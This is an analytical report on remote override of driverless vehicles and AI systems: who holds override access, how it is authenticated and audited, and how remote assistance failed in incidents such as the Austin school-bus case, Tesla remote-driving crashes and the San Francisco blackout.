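# Who can override deployed robots and AI systems, and how that access is audited

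## What an override is and who can hold one

An override is a command from a person or an outside system that takes precedence over what a deployed machine or AI model would otherwise do. Driverless taxis, delivery robots, connected tractors and AI models that run on a company's servers often have a built-in channel for such commands, which lets someone other than the user stop the system, steer it, lock it or change how it behaves. This is useful when a stuck car blocks a street or a faulty update needs reversing, but anyone who obtains access to the channel can also send commands through it.

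A machine's vendor makes or supplies it, and its operator runs it day to day. These can be two companies, but in the robotaxi business they are often the same one. A robotaxi's automated driving system (ADS) is the combination of hardware and software that drives the car without a human driver.

### Kinds of override

The mildest kind of override is advice. For example, a remote assistant might tell a car that a lane is closed and propose a way round it. AVSC (2023), a consortium of automated vehicle developers, defines remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations from a remote location, without direct control of the vehicle. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes driving, fallback manoeuvres and any immediate safety-critical intervention from the term.

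Companies and critics disagree about whether a remote assistant's advice is an override. Seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, wrote that its trucks act on a suggestion only when they can do so safely. May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for city transit, wrote that its assistants are incapable of overriding the vehicle. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues instead that somebody who decides whether a light is red, or whether a dark shape is a pedestrian, is making a driving decision, even without a steering wheel. Koopman's main example is from January 2024, when a Waymo robotaxi followed a remote operator's wrong command and ran a red light, and a moped rider with a green light fell. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey,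 cites a finding by US accident investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

Koopman's argument seems stronger. A car can itself detect an obstacle in a proposed path, so it can reject bad advice about the path. If it needs a human to tell it what a signal means, it has much less to check the answer against, and the human's answer may well determine how the car interprets the signal.

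A stop command halts the machine. A vehicle should end up in a minimal risk condition, which the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for driverless cars (*Order to Adopt*) define as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition concerns only crashes, so a car stopped across the doors of a fire station may well satisfy it. The same rules count prompting a car to fall back to this condition as remote assistance, so an "adviser" in California can also trigger a stop. Immobilisation goes further than a stop because the machine cannot move or start again until somebody releases it.

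Remote driving, also called teleoperation, lets a person outside the vehicle directly control its steering, braking or acceleration. Tesla permits it as a last resort at up to 10 mph, but most of the other six companies told Markey that their staff cannot do it.

Other overrides are less visible. Changing a setting might unlock the doors, alter the destination, lower the top speed or mark a district as off limits, and the change can stay in force long after the person who made it has logged off. Replacing the software is the most powerful override, because anyone who can issue an update that the machine accepts can add, remove or alter every other kind. A vendor can also cut off a service without sending the machine a command, by closing the account or shutting down the server the machine depends on. For a hosted AI model this is the simplest override, because the model stays on the vendor's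 computers and the vendor can stop answering requests.

For robots that plan their own tasks, the timing of human intervention also matters. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lists five modes of human authority: approving an action beforehand, approving only high-risk actions, interrupting at any time, taking direct control, and reviewing the action afterwards. Reviewing an action afterwards does not override it, because the robot has already acted.

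### What an "override code" is

Today, anyone overriding a machine usually needs an account, a cryptographic key or a signed token rather than a number typed on a keypad. A token is a short message that typically states who holds it, what the holder may do and until when. A server signs it with a secret key, and the machine checks the signature before it acts. May Mobility uses digital certificates to verify the identity of both the vehicle and the remote system, and it blocks expired commands. Tesla and Waymo require their remote staff to log in with a hardware device.

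Anyone who learns a keypad code can use it, whereas an account can be assigned to one named person and limited to certain functions. The account can also stop working on the day that person leaves, but only if someone closes it.

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, shows that a person can reach a vehicle's controls without being authorized to use them. The car typically has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide*. In September 2026 two riders filmed a hidden joystick on its touchscreen, but according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*, neither could move the car with it. In its rescue sheet for the Cybercab, Tesla tells emergency crews to request control from its support desk and to be in uniform.

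### The holders

Seven sorts of holder turn up again and again, each with a plausible reason for wanting access.

| Holder | Why it wants access | Harm if it misuses access |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | To repair faults, send updates and recover stuck machines | One bad command reaches every machine it has supplied; it can lean on customers in a dispute |
| Operator | To keep the service running and clear blocked roads | It puts its schedule before the safety of bystanders, then edits the records it keeps |
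| Owner | To recover stolen property and decide how the machine is used | The owner removes safety limits, or tracks and locks in whoever is using the machine |
| Remote contractor | To do the assistance work for the operator | A careless or bribed worker sends dangerous instructions from beyond the reach of local courts |
| Lender or insurer | To protect collateral or limit losses | It disables a machine over a disputed payment, perhaps when somebody urgently needs it |
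| Police and fire crews | To clear an emergency scene or stop a dangerous vehicle | Officers detain or divert a passenger without legal grounds; impostors copy them |
| Regulator | To halt an unsafe fleet | It strands passengers, or shuts down a lawful service for political reasons |

Vendors and operators have described their override access in writing. Waymo has also described the access its contractors have. About half of its remote assistants work in the Philippines for partner firms. There appears to be no public information on whether any lender or insurer can command a driverless taxi directly.

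The table does not list passengers. The Cybercab gives them no way to take control in an emergency, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported when the car launched in Austin.

### Authority and ability

Legal authority to override a machine and the technical ability to do it are separate things, and either can exist without the other.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has plenty of authority. In July 2026 it wrote to robotaxi developers about cars that had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. Stumpf reports in *'Public Trust Is Earned'* that the agency proposed to meet the developers by the end of the year and take enforcement action against those that fail to fix the problem. That may change how companies build their cars, but it does not move a car that is blocking an ambulance.

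A firefighter in California has more direct access to the car but still depends on the manufacturer. Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, took effect on 1 July 2026. It requires the manufacturer to provide a remote human who can immobilise the car, move it as an emergency official directs, or let the official move it. If the car has an on-board override, the manufacturer must also give police and firefighters access to it. If the car has no on-board override and has lost its connection, the firefighter still has authority over it but no way to use that authority.

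The more familiar security problem is that someone can override a machine without the authority to do so. A former contractor's account may still work, a thief may hold a valid key, or a vendor may have left a remote channel in a product without telling the buyer, as security researchers found in a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. The machine cannot distinguish any of these from legitimate use because it checks only the credential, not the contract or statute behind it.

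### One stalled car, step by step

An override passes through eight steps, from the request to the withdrawal of access. In a hypothetical example, a driverless taxi in a Californian city has stopped across the exit of a fire station with its connection intact, and a fire captain needs it moved ten metres forward. The safeguards in this example come from Californian law and companies' descriptions of their own systems, so a real taxi may not have all of them.

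1. *Request.* The car may already have sent its own call for help. The captain uses the voice link on the vehicle, and under section 38751 must reach a remote human within 30 seconds.

2. *Proof of identity.* Two people have to show who they are. The remote assistant did so at the start of the shift, by logging in. The captain is harder to verify, and section 38751 prescribes no method, so the assistant may have only a uniform on a camera feed and a voice to go on. However strong the encryption further along, the decision to trust the captain rests on this.

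3. *Permission check.* Software compares the command with what the assistant's account allows. Waymo, for instance, opens to each account only the functions for which its holder has passed certification. In the robot design that Qin and colleagues propose, this check has four possible results: allow the action, deny it, refer it to a human, or modify it, for example by cutting the speed.

4. *Transmission.* The command crosses a mobile network in encrypted form. May Mobility puts the usual delay between its vehicles and its assistants at 100 to 140 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a parked car. Expiry matters more. "Move forward" may be safe when the assistant sends it and lethal a minute later, when a firefighter is standing at the bumper, so a late command should fail. If the link drops altogether, Motional, another robotaxi developer, has its cars move to a safe position or hold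 one. This car might simply stay where it is, in front of the fire engine.

5. *Check on the device.* The driving system compares the proposed move with what its sensors detect, and a Motional car will not proceed if there is an object in its path. That protects the firefighter at the bumper. It might also stop the car from obeying a lawful order because a hose lies across the road.

6. *Action.* The taxi creeps forward and stops, and the assistant immobilises it until the captain agrees to release it. Had the command failed, the crew might have had to push. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs* quotes Tesla's warning that pushing a Cybercab outside Neutral or Tow Mode can overheat the motor and risks an electric shock.

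7. *Record.* Aurora links each recorded session to the assistant's own user identification, and May Mobility writes every proposal from an assistant into the vehicle's log. Neither company mentions a matching entry for the official who asked for the move. Koopman wants states to require auditable logs of which person took part in each remote interaction. In this case that ought to include the captain.

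8. *Withdrawal of access.* The captain's say over the car should end when the engine has left, and the assistant's session should close. The assistant's account outlives both, and somebody must cancel it when the job ends. Withdrawal of a credential, so that systems stop accepting it, is called revocation. It is an easy step to neglect, because nothing goes wrong on the day that somebody forgets it.

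The experimental evidence on software checks of this sort comes only from simulated robots. Over 1,000 randomised trials, Qin and colleagues found that their control layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions but detected only 61.3 per cent of violations once an action was under way. The lower figure is weak evidence about real machines, because the researchers had set their simulated detectors to catch 60 per cent on average. A check before an action still cannot replace one during it, because someone may step in front of the robot after the action has been approved.

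### Fast access and safe access

The captain would rather have a car that any firefighter could move at once, with no call or login, but a car thief could use that access too. Narrower, slower access is harder to abuse but may come too late in an emergency.

The Cybercab's touchscreen is a small example of the same conflict. *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* (Chemello, 2026) reports the concern that the screen might not work for a firefighter whose hands are gloved, sweaty or dirty, or when the car is damaged. A firefighter wearing gloves could use a mechanical lever, but so could anyone else who climbed in.

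Security designers have a partial answer called break-glass access, named after the glass pane over a fire alarm. It quickly gives someone in an emergency access they don't normally have, and a reviewer later checks how they used it. Because much of the checking happens after the act instead of before, it deters people who expect to be identified but does little against a stranger with a stolen credential.

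California requires a human to answer within 30 seconds. However, the local penalties for blocking emergency crews will apply only after 30 minutes, and only from July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

The conflict eases if people with quick access can do only a little with it. Under section 38751, an emergency dispatcher can send a message that marks an area to avoid, and the company must direct its whole fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. A false message would be a nuisance across a district, but its sender could not use it to drive a car into anyone. Firefighters don't need a software update key to clear a blocked doorway, and someone who stole one could change how every car in the fleet drives.

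## How remote staff intervene in driverless vehicles

The most detailed public account of remote staff comes from Senator Markey's inquiry. On 3 February 2026 he wrote to seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles in the United States: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Markey (2026) asked 14 questions, including whether staff ever drive a vehicle remotely, how often they step in, where they work, how long messages take to travel, how the company screens and trains them, and what had gone wrong. Aurora and Waymo replied by the deadline of 17 February, four more companies on 3 March and Tesla on 26 March. Markey's office also sent follow-up questions, and several figures in its report come from the answers.

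The companies described their own systems and chose which questions to answer. None disclosed how often its staff intervene. Question 2 asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had had none, Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, and Tesla's letter skips the question. By the time of the letters, remote drivers had crashed two Tesla robotaxis, and a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The letters are therefore good evidence of how each company intends its system to work, but not of how well it works.

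### How a car asks for help

Remote assistance usually begins with a request from the car. A Waymo car sends one when it encounters an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently continue without help. Software routes the request to an available assistant certified for the task. Tasks can range from checking that the cabin is empty to proposing a path round an obstacle. The assistant answers and returns to the pool. According to Waymo's letter, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone has answered.

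A Motional car stops, sends a description of the scene and proposes a plan. A remote assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. At May Mobility, assistants suggest or approve manoeuvres that may take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Such an approval lifts a limit that the company had set, which seems hard to reconcile with May Mobility's statement that its assistants cannot override the vehicle.

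The car then checks the advice before acting on it. Waymo describes a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it, and went once the road was clear. If no advice arrives, an Aurora truck should do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that such fallbacks assume the vehicle can reach a safe place without guidance. The objection is fair, because a car that has just asked for help with a confusing road may also have trouble finding somewhere to stop on it.

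Motional gave one of the few figures on why driverless cars need remote help. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6 per cent, because the cars have become better at changing lanes to avoid them. Motional has not disclosed the total number of interactions, so these percentages don't show whether interactions have become less frequent.

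In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, roughly one for every 43. This ratio is workable only because nobody watches a particular car and the cars don't all need help at once. Half of the assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. A US-based Event Response Team handles crashes, conversations with police and towing. Markey's office found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad, and that the others all require US licences, except for a few Motional assistants who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

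Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes at the desk. Koopman worries that a call-centre timer could push a tired assistant to press "proceed" and move on. Waymo measures its assistants' response time and accuracy, and immediately suspends their certification when they make a mistake. Outsiders can't easily tell whether assistants feel more pressure to be fast or to be right.

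### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The best public test of that claim took place in Austin, Texas, three weeks before he wrote to them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

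At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant had answered.

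The car's first response, to stop, was correct, and it apparently drove on because a remote worker wrongly answered "No". Five weeks later, Waymo wrote to Markey that it had designed the system to refuse "path suggestions that are unsafe". That assurance covers suggested paths, but not a wrong answer to a question. If the road beside the bus was clear, a check for obstacles would have found no problem with driving on. Zoox made a broader promise, that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but the robotaxi can reject such guidance only when it has already identified the situation correctly.

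The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave that answer. A poor picture, a badly laid out screen or carelessness would explain it better than the two possibilities Markey's office raised. The office wondered whether the assistant lacked a US licence, which looks unlikely because the assistant was in Michigan rather than the Philippines. It also wondered whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, which looks unlikely because the typical delay from Waymo's American centres is about a seventh of a second and the car was standing still.

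It is also possible that the car would have moved off anyway. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix in November 2025, two months before the Austin incident. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after the fix. There appears to be no public count of how many involved a remote assistant.

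In January, Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the company's cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the Austin events had caused a collision, and that the company was confident its cars do better than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes the company as saying that it has received no citations since March 2026. That would be an improvement, but it does not show whether the cars got better at recognising buses or the assistants got better at answering.

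In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that investigators have since added a case in which a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March. A company can make such mistakes rarer before the investigation ends. Wrongly telling a car to go could kill a child, while wrongly telling it to keep waiting only causes a delay, so the software could ask a second assistant to confirm any answer that releases a car from a legal duty to stop.

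### When a person takes the controls

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that it allows remote driving. According to its letter, remote staff should first try smaller commands. They can move the car a short way forwards or backwards, lock or unlock the doors, reboot systems and change the destination.

A takeover goes through several checks besides the hardware login. Remote drivers cannot connect to cars at will, because internal software assigns them cases. The system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health. The driver can take control only at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in the same letter Tesla says the car must start from a standstill. The automated driving system then has to grant access, and the software enforces the 10 mph cap. Tesla does not explain in the letter what the car does if the connection fails during remote driving, which is an important omission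 because the driver could then neither see the road nor brake.

Tesla has remote driving so that it can promptly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a firefighter or a Tesla employee to fetch it. The wait can matter, as it did when a Waymo car got stuck halfway through a U-turn in Austin in the early hours of 1 March 2026 and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios' *Which way, Waymo?* (2026) describes how a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, climbed in and, after nearly a minute, drove it away. The episode lasted under three minutes and had no serious consequences, according to the company and the police. It would have lasted longer if no officer had been nearby.

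Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. The company does not count it as remote driving, but a person decides that the car should move, and the fixed speed and steering leave very little for the car's software to control.

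### Delay and distance

A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the driver's commands take another moment to reach the car. Engineers call this delay latency. The table gives the one-way latencies that Markey's office obtained.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Did not provide a figure | Did not provide a figure |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
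| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to assistant, 80 ms back | No published figure |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No published figure |
| Tesla | Did not provide a figure | Did not provide a figure |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No published figure |
| Zoox | No published figure | 333 ms |

Latency matters far more when staff drive a vehicle remotely than when they only advise it. Tesla's staff do drive remotely, so its latency would be the most useful figure, but the company did not provide it.

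No federal standard limits the delay in remote driving, and the evidence for any particular threshold is weaker than it sounds. Markey cited a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as showing that a delay of 300 milliseconds can reduce driving performance. In the later report, his office cited the same study for the stronger claim that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Driving somewhat worse may still be safe enough at walking pace but could be deadly on a fast road.

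A short calculation shows why speed matters so much. Suppose that somebody steps in front of a remotely driven car. The picture has to reach the driver and the command has to come back, which takes 600 milliseconds if each leg takes 300, the slowest typical figure in the table. Suppose also that the driver needs one second to react. That second is an assumption, and a distracted driver would need longer. The car keeps its speed until the command arrives, so it covers:

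- at 10 mph (4.5 metres per second): 4.5 × 1.6 ≈ 7 metres
- at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second): 13.4 × 1.6 ≈ 21 metres

The car then needs further distance to brake. Network delay accounts for only part of the distance travelled before braking, just under 3 metres at 10 mph and 8 metres at 30 mph, because a driver in the seat would also need time to react. Halving the network delay would save 4 metres at 30 mph, while slowing the car from 30 mph to 10 mph would save about 14. Tesla's speed cap therefore probably protects people better than a faster connection would.

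That calculation does not apply to remote assistance, because there the car brakes for itself. Delay matters there if the assistant's answer is out of date by the time it reaches the car. Markey's office points out that the delay to Waymo's overseas staff is two-thirds longer than the delay to its American staff. The difference adds a fifth of a second to the round trip, in an exchange that lasts seconds. The time the assistant takes to look and decide is likely to be a bigger problem.

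A remote assistant's answer can be outdated by the time the car receives it. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, cites a case, recounted by Axios, in which a Waymo assistant told a car to turn left at a light that looked yellow on the remote screen but had already turned red. (This may be the January 2024 red-light incident that Koopman describes.) Cummings thinks having the assistants closer to the cars would help. It would help slightly, but it would help more if the car discarded an answer when the scene had changed since its request, provided that it could detect the change.

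### Five crashes under remote driving

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA. Until May 2026, Tesla had the regulator redact the descriptions in its reports as confidential business information. When Tesla stopped, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that at least two of the crashes had happened with a remote driver in control. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) added another in July, and by October Lambert's *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (2026) had counted five.

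| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump beside a dead-end road | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV, near a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

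All five crashes happened at speeds under Tesla's cap. The three most recent caused only property damage, according to Electrek and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. In the first two, an employee acting as safety monitor was already in the car and had asked for help, so remote driving can hardly have saved Tesla from sending somebody out, although the monitor may not have been in a position to drive.

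Latency could plausibly have contributed to the two faster crashes. Under the same assumptions, a car at 8 mph travels nearly 6 metres before a command takes effect. At 0.4 mph it travels about 30 centimetres, though a car next to a parked SUV may have had no more room than that. In Houston, the remote driver's view seems to have been the problem, because Tesla described the stump as hidden.

As Lambert's article notes, every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but this was inevitable because the database contains only crashes. If a remote driver frees a stuck car without hitting anything, the database does not include the takeover. Tesla does not publish how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the five crashes came from ten takeovers or ten thousand.

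Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical reading of Tesla's figures, attributes five of the company's 43 robotaxi crashes to remote drivers and finds no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. The comparison is limited because Waymo and Zoox say publicly that they don't drive remotely, so they would not be expected to have such crashes. A fairer comparison would weigh the harm from Tesla's takeovers against the harm from cars that stay stuck until a person arrives, but no company has published the data for it.

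### Where advice ends and driving begins

In all five of these Tesla crashes, a person was controlling the car remotely, yet Motorhead found that Tesla had reported its automated system as "verified engaged" each time. Two of the five reports mentioned the remote driver only in the description, not in the field meant for that information.

For the other companies, the dispute is over whether their assistants are driving at all. According to Koopman, the industry's position is that a remote worker without a steering wheel is not driving, so the computer must be driving and is therefore responsible for safety. Koopman proposes instead to test whether the remote worker's decision can harm other road users, and many ordinary assistance tasks meet that test. An assistant may have to interpret the hand signals of someone directing traffic, decide when a car may enter the opposite lane to get round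 an obstruction, or judge whether it is safe to move a car after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian.

Waymo's remote staff have had to decide whether to move a car after a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a schoolchild while braking from 17 mph. The child got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. To show how such a move can go wrong, Koopman cites a robotaxi run by Cruise that dragged a trapped pedestrian as it pulled over. That car had not waited for remote staff. If it had, and an assistant had told it to go ahead, few people would have described the assistant as only an adviser.

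The companies reply that the car does the driving throughout. An assistant cannot steer it into anybody, and it still has a driver if the connection drops. Aurora adds a security argument: because its trucks have no remote controls for steering, braking or acceleration, an intruder cannot use them either. Waymo also rejects Markey's comparison of remote assistants with aircraft dispatchers, on the grounds that dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish while its assistants answer single requests. (Aurora, for its part, likens its own assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.)

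This reply is convincing about physical control, because a remote driver steered a Tesla into a fence at 8 mph and a car that checks its own path should refuse such a command. It is much less convincing about judgement, given what followed a one-word answer in Austin. Markey's original letter conceded that remote assistants do not directly control the vehicle, but added that specific instructions can in practice be hard to distinguish from operating it. A rule limited to people with remote steering controls would cover the Tesla employee who bumped an SUV at 0.4 mph but not the assistant who told a car that the bus had no active signals.

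## Emergencies that affect a whole fleet

The wrong answer in Austin sent one car past a school bus, but control can also fail across a whole fleet. Too many cars can need a person at the same time, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025, or a single command or fault can stop them all. In the Chinese city of Wuhan, at least 100 robotaxis stopped on one evening in March 2026, apparently from a shared cause.

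### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city, and police officers had to direct traffic. Fortune described Waymo cars stopped at the dead signals with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the intersection.

According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests spiked faster than the assistants could answer them. Cars waited in the road for answers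 and added to the jam.

Before Waymo published this account, the legal scholar Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the mobile network might have failed along with the power, or that the cars might have refused everything the assistants proposed. A general loss of contact doesn't fit Waymo's description, because a backlog can form only if requests are getting through, though some cars may well have lost their connection.

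City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. In its summary, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Fortune reported that the company operated only hundreds of cars in the city, so the SFCTA figure may count stoppages rather than separate cars. Someone had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times, and city emergency crews did this at least twice. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout.

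Emergency crews had a hotline for such cases, but Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had slowed the hotline too. City officials said one response took almost an hour. Most worryingly, a fire captain entitled to have a car moved was, in effect, competing for attention with requests from hundreds of cars about whether they could cross a junction.

At the hearing Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, when it would have more capacity, or the ratio of remote staff to cars. (It had given Senator Markey both numbers needed for that ratio two weeks earlier.)

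Waymo eventually used a fleet-wide command, a single instruction that takes effect on many machines at once. It paused the service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Koopman told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

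### How a queue gets out of hand

A simple calculation supports Koopman's view about timing. Suppose 70 assistants are available, the number Waymo had on duty across all its cities in February 2026. Suppose also that an assistant spends 30 seconds on each request, and that a car drives for 2 minutes after each answer before it needs another. These two times are assumptions, because Waymo has not published the real figures.

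- The assistants can clear 70 × 2 = 140 requests a minute.
- Without a queue, a car sends a request every 2.5 minutes (2 minutes of driving and half a minute for the answer).
- The assistants can therefore keep up with 140 × 2.5 = 350 cars.

With 800 cars on the road, the assistants still clear 140 requests a minute, so each car gets its turn every 800 ÷ 140 ≈ 5.7 minutes. On average, it drives for 2 of those minutes and stands still waiting for a response for the other 3.7. That wait is about seven times as long as the earlier 30 seconds, although the fleet is only a little over twice the size that the assistants could handle.

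The number of cars actually moving is even more telling. At any moment it is 140 × 2 = 280, whether the fleet has 350 cars or 800. Every car beyond the 350th just adds one more stationary car to the street. In these conditions, an operator that takes 450 cars off the road carries no fewer passengers, and it leaves 70 cars standing instead of 520. (Real requests come in bunches, so short queues would form somewhat earlier than this.)

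The calculation also shows that a shortage of assistants can't fully explain the delays. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second confirmation, 70 assistants could have handled them in 50 minutes of steady work. A car would wait 40 minutes in an orderly queue only if the fleet had nearly 5,900 cars, far more than Waymo had in the whole country. So some of the assumptions must be too optimistic. Perhaps the assistants needed much longer than 30 seconds to make sense of a chaotic junction. At five minutes per request, the average response with 800 cars rises to 55 minutes, in the range of the worst delays the city complained about.

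The order in which staff answer the cars' requests may matter as much as how many they answer. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck in a row, answering the third doesn't help until the first has moved, and by then the third may need to send a new request. A system that treats every car as independent can waste much of its staff's time. Smith suspects that companies are generally poor at sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, and that this can cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a system to handle urgent problems first and had given its hotline dispatchers more training.

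Waymo's main change was to the cars' software, which now receives information about power cuts across the whole fleet so that cars in a blackout can cross dark junctions more decisively and ask for human help less often. This addresses the source of the spike in requests, and it is probably the right choice for a four-way stop, where a car can detect most of what it needs. But it also removes a human check from each crossing made without a request, so if the software misjudges some kind of junction, nobody will be consulted before the car crosses.

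### The Fourth of July

Half a year later the city had another jam, this time without a blackout. After the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, people posted many videos of motionless Waymo cars on social media, and the reports largely hold up. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) counted dozens of stranded vehicles in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, and one witness saw about 20. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Waymo put the number at "several" and confirmed that its roadside team had to clear them. According to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, some had run out of battery and were towed away.

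The cause is less clear. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures. Many people nearby also lost mobile phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection cannot get help. He added that even with a perfect connection, a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Both explanations are plausible and may be true together, since a crowd big enough to overload the phone network would also be hard for many cars to navigate.

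SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a report that one jam formed because a line of Waymo cars waited behind a disabled one at a street corner instead of driving round it. Human drivers gradually realised the line wasn't moving and overtook it, while traffic behind them backed up into the Presidio. Sam Gebler, the president of the city's firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first car in such a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

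Better information about power cuts could hardly have helped with any of this. A company can remove each known cause of mass requests and still have only the same few dozen people to answer them when a new cause appears. Waymo replied that its cars had coped well with other big events, including World Cup matches. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state government and asked that companies prove they are ready for large crowds before they deploy. He had to ask the state because California regulates these cars at state level, and a mayor cannot set standards for them or order them off the road.

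### The Wuhan outage

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving calls about cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars had stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Other vehicles hit some of them, but the police reported no injuries.

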